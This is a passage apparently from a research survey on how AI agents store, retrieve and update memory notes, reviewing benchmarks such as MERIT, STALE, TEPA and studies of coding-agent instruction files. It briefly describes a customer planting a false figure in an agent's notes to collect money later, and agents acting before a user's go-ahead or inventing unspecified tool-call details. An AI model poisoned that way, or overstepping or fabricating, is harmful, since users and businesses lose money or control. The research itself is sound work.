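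| Fact store | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.90 / 0.90 |

Agents given full transcripts scored 1.00 throughout, and agents without memory scored at most 0.05. Transcripts keep events in order, so the model can see which value came last. A rewritten summary usually drops the old value, as a fact store does. A retrieval store may return both values, as with the supplier's two addresses. The hybrid did worse than the fact store alone in all three domains of the pilot because its retrieval half returned old values.

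Retrieval was also erratic. Three runs of the same customer support setup, differing only in their random starting point, scored 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75, so a single test could have been misleading.

Overwriting protects an agent only if the software extracts the right facts. In the pilot, Mishra and Mishra first used hand-written patterns to extract facts for the store, then replaced the patterns with a language model. On IT tasks that needed several facts, success fell from 1.00 to 0.40 because the model missed details that the patterns had caught. Summaries, however, were better when a model wrote them. They scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on changed facts, while a crude version that just cut off the text scored between 0.00 and 0.15.

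### Did the agent ignore the note?

MERIT also records what an agent does once the right value is in its context. In the pilot, the retrieval store returned the latest value of a changed fact in 55 sessions, and the agent acted on that value in 30 of them (55%). Mishra and Mishra call the remaining 45% the "ignore rate", which overstates the neglect they found. In their transcripts, the old and new values often appeared together, and the agent picked the old one, averaged the two or asked the user which was right. Asking seems reasonable when two refunds conflict, but it would count as ignoring the note.

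If the 55 cases were independent, the true rate of acting on the right value could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 67%. The tracking software can also miss cases where the agent used a value, because it looks for the exact value in the agent's tool calls and the agent may have written it in another format. A person checked 100 sessions without seeing the software's verdicts and reached the same verdict on 93. In the other seven, the person judged that the agent had used the value, but the software had not detected it. Mishra and Mishra warn that their software undercounts use and that the true ignore rate is probably lower than the one they report.

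They repeated one part of the experiment, the customer support task with changed refunds, with two newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.00 without memory, 0.75 with the retrieval store, and 1.00 with the fact store, the summary or the full transcripts. Retrieval was still a problem, and Sonnet 5 scored lower with it than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 0.90 on the same kind of task.

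Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 0.00 without memory, but it reached only 0.75 with full transcripts, on which every other model had a perfect score. When it failed, it quoted the right amount but declined to pay and asked for a supervisor to confirm, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had told it. MERIT counts that as a failure, but a shop might well prefer it. If an agent paid out whatever its notes recorded, a customer could get a false figure into the notes in one session and collect the money in the next. The result comes from one domain and a small number of tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often models behave this way.

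### Remembering a preference and acting on it

MERIT has no questions about what the agent remembers, so when an agent fails, it may be unclear whether it lost the fact or didn't use it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested both recall and use of the same information. They gave 16 systems the conversations of 50 invented users, who had 1,000 preferences in total. Some systems had dedicated memory software, and others read the whole history. For a user with a pollen allergy, the "Know" test might ask, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" test might ask for a location and packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning the allergy. Each test ran in its own session, so one test could not remind the agent of the answer to the other.

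Their main measure is the utilisation rate:

utilisation rate = (preferences the agent both recalled and acted on) / (preferences the agent recalled)

GPT-4o mini had a utilisation rate of 16.3% when it read the whole history and 54.6% when it used Mem0's memory system. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet reading the whole history, acted on about two-thirds of what it recalled. Claude recalled 99% of the preferences that users had stated outright, so forgetting can explain very little of its failure to act on them.

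The Act test may be somewhat too strict. A second language model compares each reply with one the tested model wrote without memory, and passes the reply only if it takes better account of the preference. If the reply without memory happened to suggest an indoor picnic, a good reply with memory might not pass. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because most generic advice would not suit a particular person so well.

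Health preferences had the lowest utilisation rate. Preferences about therapy and emotional life had the second lowest, although agents recalled them better than any other kind. Getting from an allergy to the choice of a picnic spot takes more reasoning than getting from a liking for Thai food to the choice of a restaurant. A mistake about an allergy can also do the most harm.

Feng and colleagues then examined why Mem0's system failed in the 722 cases where it had recalled a preference but not acted on it. They first gave the model the passage of conversation that contained the preference. If it passed the Act test, they attributed the original failure to retrieval. If it still failed, they gave it the preference as a plain statement, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If it then passed, they concluded that it had failed to understand the passage. Otherwise, they concluded that it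 had failed to apply what it knew.

Retrieval accounted for 31% of the failures, comprehension for 53% and application for 16%. When users had stated their preferences outright, retrieval was the largest cause, at 49%. The system had found those same preferences when asked about them directly. A search for "seasonal allergies" is much more likely to find a note about pollen than a search for "spring picnic", so the system can retrieve a note for one request and miss it for the next.

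The 16%, about 117 of 722 cases, are the closest to an agent that is given a plain note and doesn't act on it. All of them involved GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. The other 84% matter just as much for the office agent, because the harm to a user whose email has gone is the same whichever step failed.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mem2ActBench*, found a similar split in the causes of failure on tasks where an agent has to fill in the details of a tool call from earlier conversations. A user might say "book that flight", and the agent has to supply the city and date. They wrote 400 such tasks. Experts checked a sample of 200 and judged that 91.3% could not be done without memory.

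Shen and colleagues score the details with F1, which combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the required entries that it supplied. A perfect score is 100. The agent scored 10.0 with no retrieval, 30.7 with the best ordinary search and 53.8 when the researchers gave it exactly the right memories. Better search could therefore raise the score by about 23 points at most, to just over half of the maximum.

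In stronger memory systems, a larger share of the failures came after the system had found the right text, although failed searches remained the most common cause. Agents also did badly on long, exact values such as addresses and web links, where one wrong character spoils the entry, so they might get the supplier's new address wrong too. When a user had never specified a detail, the agent often invented a plausible one instead of leaving the tool's default in place. The tests used the older Qwen2.5 models, so the scores probably understate what a current agent can do. On the other hand, the tests included phrases like "that flight" and "my previous preference", from which an agent can tell that it needs to look something up. The latte order in DolphinBench has no such cue.

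### Instruction files for programming agents

In all the preceding tests, success depends on memory. Programmers, however, write AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files hoping to help an agent with ordinary work, much of which it could do without them. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured whether the files help. They collected 138 tasks, each a bug fix or a new feature, from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. They added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established test based on popular projects that have no such files. Four combinations of model and harness attempted the tasks without a file, with a model-generated file and, where one existed, with the developers' file. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked.

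On the 138 tasks, the agents succeeded about 60% of the time without a file. The developers' files raised this by 2.4 percentage points, and the generated files lowered it by about 2. On SWE-bench Lite, the generated files lowered the success rate by half a percentage point. None of these changes was statistically significant, meaning that differences this large could easily arise by chance. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. The rise in cost was statistically significant.

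The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They also ran more tests, searched more and read more of the project's code, which explains much of the extra cost. The notes changed what the agents did but didn't make them noticeably more likely to finish the job.

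An average of 1.6 uses per task doesn't show that an agent used uv every time it should have. Occasional lapses are acceptable in using a preferred tool, but not in following a rule against deleting email.

Many of the instruction files described the project's folders and what each contained. Agents that received such a description took about as many steps to reach the relevant code as agents that did not. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and read it again even though the text was already in its context.

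Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the generated files mostly repeated the projects' own documentation, so they deleted the documentation and ran the experiment again, leaving out Claude Code to save money. The generated files now raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the files developers had written. The gain is small, but the generated files had not helped at all when the agent could read the same information in the documentation.

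*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 17 tasks from three projects. The agents worked with no instruction file, with the whole file in every prompt, or with a set of topic files they could choose to open. Over 288 runs, Claude Code succeeded 53% of the time with no file and 56% with either the full file or the topic files. Codex succeeded 59% of the time with no file, 57% with the full file and 53% with the topic files.

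Khatri puts the effect of the files at less than 10 percentage points in either direction for Claude Code and less than 15 for Codex. The experiment was too small to make these bounds firm. By Khatri's own calculation, it would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that an average near zero can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others.

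Khatri's study of the failures is more informative than the averages. Khatri looked at several near misses and found none that a missing fact about the project would explain. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but its code instead retried after the login had failed. In another, the agent built an entire optimisation step but introduced a bug. When Khatri reran two of the near misses, the instruction file never turned a failure into a pass.

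One warning did seem to help. The file for a project called opshin includes a note that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt. The average time per attempt fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. Khatri noticed this after the main analysis, and it rests on five tasks, so it is only a promising lead. But it makes sense, because an agent new to a project has no quick way to discover that the tests are slow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise suggests that a short project-specific command may save enough failed exploration to justify loading it every time.

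Khatri also cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, in which agents with AGENTS.md files finished sooner and wrote less. Khatri suggests that its results may differ from those of Gloaguen and colleagues because one team tested Codex and the other tested Claude, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested both.

### Anthropic's 39% gain

Anthropic reported a much larger benefit when it released its memory tool. In *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, it says that the tool and context editing together improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 39% over a baseline. Context editing alone improved it by 29%, so most of the gain did not require notes.

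Anthropic reported a gain of 29% with context editing alone and 39% with the memory tool added. If both gains are relative to the same baseline, adding the memory tool improved the score by about 8% over context editing alone (from 129 to 139, with the baseline set at 100). Anthropic did not report results for the memory tool without context editing, so this doesn't measure what notes achieve by themselves. It also left out the baseline score and the number of tasks. Without the baseline, a gain of about 39% could be a rise from 20% to 28% or from 60% to 83%. With few enough tasks, the difference between 29% and 39% could be chance.

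Notes should still help here, because once context editing has cleared a search result, the agent keeps the finding only if it has written it down. The agent could run the search again, but that takes time and may not turn up the same page.

### When a note is worth having

These results look contradictory until we ask what each agent could have done without its notes. The benefit of a note on a given task is a difference between two probabilities:

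benefit = P(success with the note) − P(success without it)

In MERIT, the probability of success without notes is zero by design, because the leak check removes every other route to the answer. A benefit of 0.55 to 1.00 is possible only because this baseline is so low. On the 138 programming tasks, agents already succeeded about 60% of the time without notes, so notes could add at most about 40 percentage points, and much of that may depend on skill that no file can supply. An agent can also read the code itself, so a note that describes a folder saves it only a quick look at the folder, and reading the note takes time.

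Notes therefore help most when they contain something the agent needs and can't find elsewhere. Deleting the documentation made the programming tasks slightly more like MERIT, and the generated files began to help. The warning about slow tests and a note of an executive's favourite café are useful for the same reason.

Neither kind of study therefore predicts how much notes will help in a real office, which depends on how many tasks need them. Suppose one task in ten depends on something that only the notes contain, and notes raise success on those tasks from 0 to 80%. Overall success then rises by 8 percentage points, which a small trial could easily miss, even though the agent can't do those tasks without the notes.

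If the supplier's new address is also in an email that the agent can search, the note mostly saves time. But if the user gave the rule about deleting email only once, in a chat that has since ended, the agent can learn the rule only from the note. It is also harder to tell whether such a note works, because these benchmarks mostly reward an agent for acting and seldom test whether it can hold back. MERIT happens to provide a little evidence about this. In 22 of the pilot's probe sessions, the change that the agent was supposed to make had already been made when the session began. The user had told the agent to wait, but an agent had presumably acted too early in a previous session.

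## What happens when a note is out of date?

An agent can record a supplier's address correctly, retrieve it later, and still post a contract to an empty building because the supplier has moved. Whether the agent could have known this depends on what information it received after writing the note. If the supplier sent a correction and the agent saved it beside the old address, the agent has to choose between the two. If someone mentioned a party at the supplier's new offices without giving the new address, the agent has to infer that its note is out of date. If the supplier told nobody at the firm about the move, the agent has to check the address itself.

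### An old note beside its correction

In MERIT, Mishra and Mishra saw agents act on an old value when a search returned it along with the new one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the old value in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They took 74 questions from MemoryAgentBench, a memory test in which numbered statements arrive in order and a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one about the same fact. For each question, they built two contexts of four statements. One held the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The other was identical except that the obsolete statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. They told the model in the prompt that higher-numbered statements were newer.

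Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answered all 74 questions correctly when the obsolete statement was left out of its context, but only 33 when it was included. Qwen3-14B, from 2025, dropped from 74 correct answers to 65. In all 50 cases where adding the obsolete statement led to a wrong answer, the model gave the obsolete value even though the newer statement was also in its context.

MemoryAgentBench uses invented corrections, however, so the outdated value often matches what a model learned in training. In one example, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on its training rather than an old note. Models don't learn a supplier's address in training, so outdated answers could be less common in an office.

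The benchmark's answer key also has errors. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found 67 questions whose official answer follows only from statements that the test had replaced. These errors probably didn't affect the swap, because Qwen2.5 matched the official answer on all 74 questions when the obsolete statement was absent.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. When a question asked for the current value, similarity search ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time. Sorting the two best matches by date put the right statement first 92.5% of the time. But after the sorting, Qwen2.5-14B, which read the top five results, answered 33% of the questions correctly, down from 56%. Another model, GLM-4.6, improved from 61% to 68%.

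A second comparison shows why a correct first result wasn't enough. Murshed built two stores and tested them on 468 questions. For each question, both returned the same statement first. One store had removed old versions of each fact, while the other still returned them lower in the list. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98% of the questions correctly from the store without old versions and 33% from the store with them. GLM-4.6 scored 98% and 68%, respectively.

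The remedy that takes the least work is to show the model the date of each statement, which adds only a few words per note. Qwen2.5-14B's score on the store with old versions rose from 33% to 98% when the year was printed beside every statement. But the dates have to be right, and the memory system has to return them. Murshed found that Mem0 doesn't return a date of validity.

The numbering in the swap experiment should have worked like dates, but it wasn't enough to correct Qwen2.5-7B's answers. That model is half the size of the one Murshed used, and the correct answers also conflicted with its training. Either difference could explain why the numbering failed.

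### Retiring the old note

If the memory system removes the old address from its search results, the model no longer has to choose. The system can overwrite the old note, as a fact store does, or mark it as invalid and keep it, as a temporal graph does.

Both methods require software to recognise that two notes concern the same fact. Murshed made this harder by shortening each name after its first mention, as people do in conversation. A store that matched exact names ranked the current statement first for 97% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for only 17% with short forms. A matcher with a list of alternative names reached 78% with short forms. In the office, software could easily treat "the supplier", the firm's full name and its initials as three separate subjects, each with its own address.

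A system can also mark a note as out of date and still return it in searches. Murshed tested several memory products on 150 facts. One of them, Graphiti, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as ended, but its default search ignored the marks and ranked the current fact first for 35% of questions. This rose to 83% when Murshed changed the search to put valid facts first.

Automatic editing can also delete facts that are still true. ERASE, a published method that Murshed rebuilt, retrieves the five stored facts nearest to each new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. With GLM-4.6 making these decisions, it did better than every commercial and open-source product in the test. With Qwen2.5-14B, it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement hadn't mentioned, and for 13% of the facts, the search afterwards returned no version, current or outdated.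 An office agent with the same fault could delete one supplier's address after being told that another supplier had moved.

The difference between the two models suggests that a good enough model could edit safely, but recent models still do poorly at keeping a store up to date. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term work with users, tested updating separately from saving and searching. Sixteen open-weight models averaged an F1 of 18.6% for making the right edits, and four proprietary models averaged 24.5%.

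Overwriting also works only if the latest note is the right one. *MoM* (2026) describes a test in which two reports put the same object in different places, with nothing to show which was newer or more reliable. A store that keeps only the last report gives one confident answer, which is right half the time. The paper's system marked the location as contested until further evidence settled it, and then answered correctly in 97.9% of 140 trials. If two colleagues give the office agent different addresses on the same afternoon, it should keep both and ask which is right.

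### An event that makes a note false without mentioning it

A user tells an assistant that he cycles to work every day. Months later he asks how to recover from a broken leg. The assistant should stop planning bicycle journeys for a while, even though he hasn't contradicted himself and a search for "commute" may not find the message about his leg.

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios of this kind and hid each one in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. In some, the new message implies a new value for the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a flat in Portland. In others, a change in one fact makes another out of date, as the broken leg does with the commute. Language models wrote the scenarios and people checked them.

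Each scenario comes with three probes:

- **A direct question** asks whether the old belief still holds. ("Does the user still commute by cycling?")
- **A false assumption** treats the old belief as true. ("Since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan?")
- **An ordinary request** mentions neither the old belief nor the event. ("Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?")

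In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same fact, and the second is for changes that spread from one fact to another. LightMem is an existing memory system, and CUPMEM is one that Chao and colleagues built.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
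| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

A model can recognise that a note is outdated and still fail to apply the update. Qwen3.5-27B identified a changed fact 76% of the time when asked about it directly, but took the change into account in only 39% of ordinary requests. Better search would not have closed the gap for LightMem. Its search found the new information for 68% of ordinary requests, and the model still failed in 79% of those cases.

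The false-assumption probe may be too strict. Someone with a broken leg might still want a maintenance plan for his bicycle, and an assistant that supplies one hasn't necessarily forgotten the injury. Some scenarios are also debatable. In one, a scorpion driven into the user's boot by dry heat is meant to show that the user has left Portland, though a person on holiday could report the same thing. But all three probes use the same scenarios, so doubtful scenarios can't easily explain why a model recognises a change when asked and then ignores it.

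Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 date from February and March 2026, and the strongest models at the end of that year would probably score higher. Some evidence suggests that the gap has lasted, though. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, on conflicts between memories that the available information couldn't settle. The models were better at noticing and diagnosing the conflict than at lowering their confidence or asking the user.

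The renewal notice is more of a worry for the office agent than the address. The agent has a note to send the notice on Friday unless the supplier withdraws. Suppose that on Thursday the supplier writes that it is closing its business in the spring. That removes the reason for renewing, even though the supplier doesn't use the word "withdraw". Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent may drop a goal once it believes that the reason for it no longer holds. The STALE results suggest that an agent may fail to form that belief, or may state it correctly when asked and send the notice anyway.

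### Judging old notes when new information arrives

CUPMEM tries to deal with outdated notes before anyone makes a request. When a session ends, a model extracts whatever has changed in the user's life. The system then looks for old notes on the same subject and on other subjects the change might affect, so a note about an injury leads it to check notes about travel and exercise. For each old note, a model decides whether to keep it, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. The agent later answers only from notes that are still active, and an "unknown" mark stops it from falling back on the old value.

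LightMem also compares new information with old notes as it writes, but it seldom updates the old notes. It had access to the relevant old note in 60.5% of cases when the new information arrived, but it marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly by improving its answers to direct questions and to prompts containing false assumptions. On ordinary requests it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro reading the whole history with no memory system. Most user requests are ordinary, so the overall score overstates how well the system would work in daily use. A stronger model than GPT-4o mini might make better use of the corrected notes.

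Running CUPMEM on one scenario costs about $0.37, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. CUPMEM also depends on a fixed list of the areas of life that a note can belong to. Chao and colleagues drew up the list separately from the test, but both cover everyday personal matters. A firm tracking contracts and suppliers would need a different list, and CUPMEM could miss a change whose effects crossed categories in an unexpected way. *PACMI* (2026) instead records which notes depend on which others. When new evidence invalidates one note, the system can follow these links to the notes that depend on it, and it keeps the retired notes as history.

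A memory system can also check the facts before it writes a note. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) gives the model that edits the notes read-only tools for looking things up. The model uses them when it isn't sure that a note is correct, current or widely applicable. In the office, the model could check the supplier's website before replacing its address. Each check adds a few steps.

### A change that nobody writes down

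All of these write-time methods reconsider a note only when a new message arrives, so if the supplier moves and tells nobody, they leave the outdated note unchanged.

In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) simulated notes going out of date. They gave an agent running Qwen3-8B 26 notes about the sites, paths and settings of a small world, all true at the start. Over 2,000 steps, paths closed and prices changed without any announcement. On steps that relied on a note, the agent succeeded 85.8% of the time while the note was still true and 6.3% of the time once it was no longer true.

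Qwen3-8B is a small model from 2025. A stronger model might recover faster after running into a closed path, but it would have no better way to detect the closure beforehand.

### Can a stale note be worse than no note?

An agent with no notes also fails some tasks, so a low success rate with stale notes doesn't show that the agent would do better without them. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in a simulation where the right tool for a type of task changes without warning. After the change, an agent that kept every note succeeded on 21% of tasks, and an agent with no memory succeeded on 31%. The notes had helped before the change and did harm only while they were wrong.

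The paper gives a simple condition for this. Let ξ be the chance that the agent sees a stale note, η the chance that it follows a stale note it has seen, and b the benefit it gets from notes that are still true. Memory does more harm than good when

ξ × η > b

If an agent sees a stale note on 60% of tasks and follows it half the time, stale notes spoil 30% of its tasks, and its good notes have to help it succeed on at least that many more to make up for the loss. In this simulation, fixed programs rather than language models chose the actions, so the result applies to an agent of any ability that follows its notes. The simulation doesn't measure how often a real model would follow them.

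*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested real models in a game where the agent crosses a frozen lake, a grid of 64 squares, and loses if it steps into a hole. The agent had one note for each square, but about 14% of the squares had changed since the notes were made. The prompt showed the current map at every step. The table gives the share of games in which the agent fell into a hole. In the "audited" games, the model first compared the notes with the map and removed any that didn't match.

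| Model | Stale notes | Audited notes | No notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 31.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell into holes more than twice as often with stale notes as with none. It typically fell after eight or nine steps, about half the length of a successful crossing, which suggests that it walked straight into holes listed as safe in its notes. The effect was smaller in the newer models and slight in Qwen3.6-Plus. When the lake changed during the game instead of before it, GLM-5.1 did no worse with stale notes than without them.

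The game is also an unfair test of memory. The agent can see the whole map, so even a true note adds no new information, and b in the formula is close to zero. A result like this is therefore little help in judging whether notes are worth having, but it does show that some models will follow a note that contradicts evidence in the same prompt.

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied what makes a model follow an outdated note. They asked four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, questions such as which meeting room to use. An authoritative calendar listed Room B, and an old note listed Room A. Without the note, every model answered at least 98% of such questions correctly. With a plain, outdated note, only the smallest model followed it to any extent, 19% of the time.

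When the researchers disguised the outdated note to look more current, including by dating it later than the calendar entry, the larger models did worse than the smallest one. With the strongest disguise, the smallest model followed the note 63% of the time and the largest followed it every time. The larger models could read the dates correctly, so they concluded that the note was more recent than the calendar entry.

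Preferring the later of two entries may be reasonable, and the "calendar" was a line of text in the prompt, not a tool the agent could query again. But misleading dates do occur, for example when a spelling correction gives one of Claude Code's memory files a new timestamp.

Labeling each entry with its source and true date raised the largest model's accuracy from 41% to 95%, but the second-smallest reached only 72%. Removing the old note brought all four models to at least 95%. These models are far smaller than those in most commercial agents, so the exact rates may not apply to larger models. The risk of wrong dates misleading a model may be more likely to apply, because wrong dates most misled the models that read dates well.

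### Learning from failure

TEPA, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, retires a note when acting on it stops working. It counts how often experience has supported a note (s) and how often it has gone against it (f), and estimates the note's reliability as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

By default, TEPA retires a note if its estimated success rate falls below 30% after five or more observations. This rule alone would be far too slow for a note with a long record, because a note with 20 successes would have to fail 49 times before TEPA retired it. So TEPA also retires a note when its recent success rate drops below 34% over at least three attempts.

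With these rules, the success rate after the change was 95%. Nearly all the failures came in the first few attempts, before TEPA had enough evidence. A few failures do little harm when the agent is choosing between software tools, but they are serious if the agent is posting confidential contracts to the wrong building. TEPA also depends on filing each observation under the right subject. When 20% of the subject labels were wrong, the success rate fell to 78%.

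In a separate test with changing user preferences, stale notes cut the success rate to 14%, compared with 84% for an agent with no memory. A version of TEPA that tests a note before using it recovered the lost performance, but over the whole test it did no better than an agent with no memory.

### Checking a note before acting on it

With the audit on the frozen lake, an agent can find stale notes without failing first. The audit removed most of the extra deaths for GPT-4o and Claude. When Sun and Zhang gave GPT-4o a perfect list of the stale notes, it did no better than with its own audit, so its remaining deaths came from choosing bad moves.

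To audit its notes, an agent also has to perceive its surroundings accurately. When the map was a picture instead of text, GLM-5.1 lost almost all its ability to spot stale notes, though it still gave fluent reasons for its verdicts. *PreAct* (2026) applies the same kind of check to agents that operate a computer. Its agent saves the steps of a task it has solved and, when repeating them, compares each step with the live screen before acting.

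Checking the map and the screen takes little effort because they are already in front of the agent, but looking up a supplier's address takes extra work. *BlindToChange* (2026), a study of whether agents notice changes in the world, considers telling an agent to verify every fact it relies on. The agent would have to list its assumptions, check each one, and find and check a replacement for any that failed. Even then, it could check only the assumptions it had thought of.

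ERRAND, the scheduler from Wu and colleagues, therefore treats each check as a purchase. In its simplest form, the value of checking a note is

value = the smaller of q × ℓ and (1 − q) × g

A note is out of date with probability q. Acting on it loses ℓ if it is out of date and gains g if it is still true. Without a check, the agent either uses the note, with an expected loss of qℓ from it being out of date, or ignores it and gives up an expected gain of (1 − q)g. A check is worth the smaller of these two amounts, because a sensible agent that couldn't check would choose the option that loses less. The check is worth nothing when the agent is already certain whether the note is out of date.

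Suppose there is a 5% chance that the supplier has moved. If the agent is posting leaflets, a wrong address might lose $10 and a right one gain $20, so a check is worth 50 cents, or 5% of the possible loss. If it is posting an original contract, a wrong address might lose $2,000 and a right one gain $300, so a check is worth $100. A phone call that takes $2 of someone's time is therefore worth making for the contract but not for the leaflets. These figures are invented, but ERRAND uses the same reasoning, and also factors in how often the agent will use the note and how long the answer will stay good. With no limit on checking, ERRAND spent 11% of its steps on checks. Another policy, which checked eagerly, spent 71% and succeeded less often than ERRAND did under a limit.

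The note about the address is the same in both cases, and only the action differs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that no score attached to a note, such as its age or the agent's confidence in it, can determine whether the agent should check it. They also show that when the stakes are high enough and the available check is unreliable, the agent should skip the check and decline to act, since even a reassuring result wouldn't make the action safe.

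Their own system checks a note only if the result could change what the agent does. In a simulated set of tool-using tasks, an agent that never checked went ahead with a harmful action in 67% of cases, and one that checked everything did so in 24%. Their system let no harmful actions through at that stage, allowed every safe one, and cost 38% less than checking everything. On a broader count of harm, its rate was 7%, compared with 69% for the agent that never checked. But the system had learned how often notes go wrong from 2,240 training cases, and few offices have records like that.

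All these checks compare a note with something outside it. The agent can look up an address or search Thursday's mail for signs that the supplier is pulling out. But it may find nothing in the office that shows whether the user still wants it to wait for his confirmation before deleting email. It would have to ask him, and if it asked before every deletion, he would have gained little by writing the rule down.

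## What happens when an agent writes down something false?

An agent can also store a note that, unlike a stale one, was never true. This often happens when the agent guesses at the cause of what it sees and writes down only the guess. Suppose the office agent emails the supplier on Tuesday, and the email bounces because the supplier's mailbox is full. The agent concludes that the supplier has gone out of business and writes "supplier has closed".

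On Friday a new session reads the note, which doesn't mention the bounced email, so the agent can't tell that the note rests on a guess, or how weak the guess was. It believes the reason for renewing has gone, so it drops the renewal and doesn't write to the supplier, who then has no message to answer. A week later another session finds no mail from the supplier and adds "no contact since closure".

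### How a guess becomes a premise

The silence looks like confirmation, but the agent produced it by not writing. A standard rule of probability gives the weight that the silence deserves:

odds of closure afterwards = odds before × P(silence | closed) / P(silence | open)

Suppose the bounce made closure 60% likely, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the agent had written again, a week's silence might be four times as likely from a closed firm as from an open one, and the odds would rise to 6 to 1. But the agent didn't write, so silence was equally likely whether or not the firm had closed, and the odds should stay at 1.5 to 1. An agent that mistakenly counted the silence as evidence each week would multiply the odds by four each time and reach 96 to 1, or about 99%, after three weeks, without having learned anything. The numbers are invented, but the error doesn't depend on them.

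*Belief Memory* (2026) gives a similar example from software. If a call to an outside service fails and the agent stores "API X failed", it becomes less likely to call that service again. It then doesn't make the successful call that would have contradicted the note.

Memory software can also remove doubt expressed in the original words. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two products, Mem0 and LangMem, a passing remark that a user, Alice, had been promoted to administrator, which was false. In all ten trials, both products stored it as a plain fact about her access rights. A store that kept the original words never did. Kwon then gave different wordings of the claim directly to five models that were deciding on access requests. When the claim was stated as fact, every model wrongly approved 81% of the requests. When it was "Alice is probably an admin", two Claude models approved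 none and the other three approved 24% to 40%. The scenarios were few and hand-built, so the exact rates mean little, but the wording clearly affected the models' decisions.

When several agents share a memory, one agent's guess can come back to it from the others. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents write to a common store. An agent could read a claim there, reword it and save it again as if it were new support. Another agent then answered questions using only the store. If the store held a false claim and nothing against it, that agent repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time. A high rate was expected because the agent had no other source, but an agent that relies on its notes for a fact is often in the same position.

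### Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red

In early 2025 David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts to finish *Pokémon Red*, a 1990s Game Boy game in which the player explores towns and caves, collects creatures and wins badges. A full game is far too long to fit in a context window, so Claude relied on notes to remember anything but recent play.

*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a blog post by qingze, uses public sources to describe the early harness. At each step, the harness sent Claude a screenshot and some text read from the game's memory, and Claude reasoned about what to do and pressed buttons. Claude also kept an editable knowledge base, which a second instance of Claude helped maintain.

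Most of what is known about the runs comes from people who watched them. One viewer reported that by the end of an early run, the knowledge base was almost entirely false about both Claude's progress and how to proceed. Claude kept searching the southern wall of one city for a way out, and the operator eventually ended the run.

In the next run, Claude knew that Route 4 led to the next city. A cave, Mt. Moon, splits the road in two, but Claude concluded that the near half went all the way. Whenever it strayed into the cave and made progress, it let its Pokémon faint on purpose to return to the entrance, then resumed looking for a path that doesn't exist. Its belief kept it away from the evidence that would have corrected it. It got through after 69 hours in the area, once the second Claude noticed that it was going in circles.

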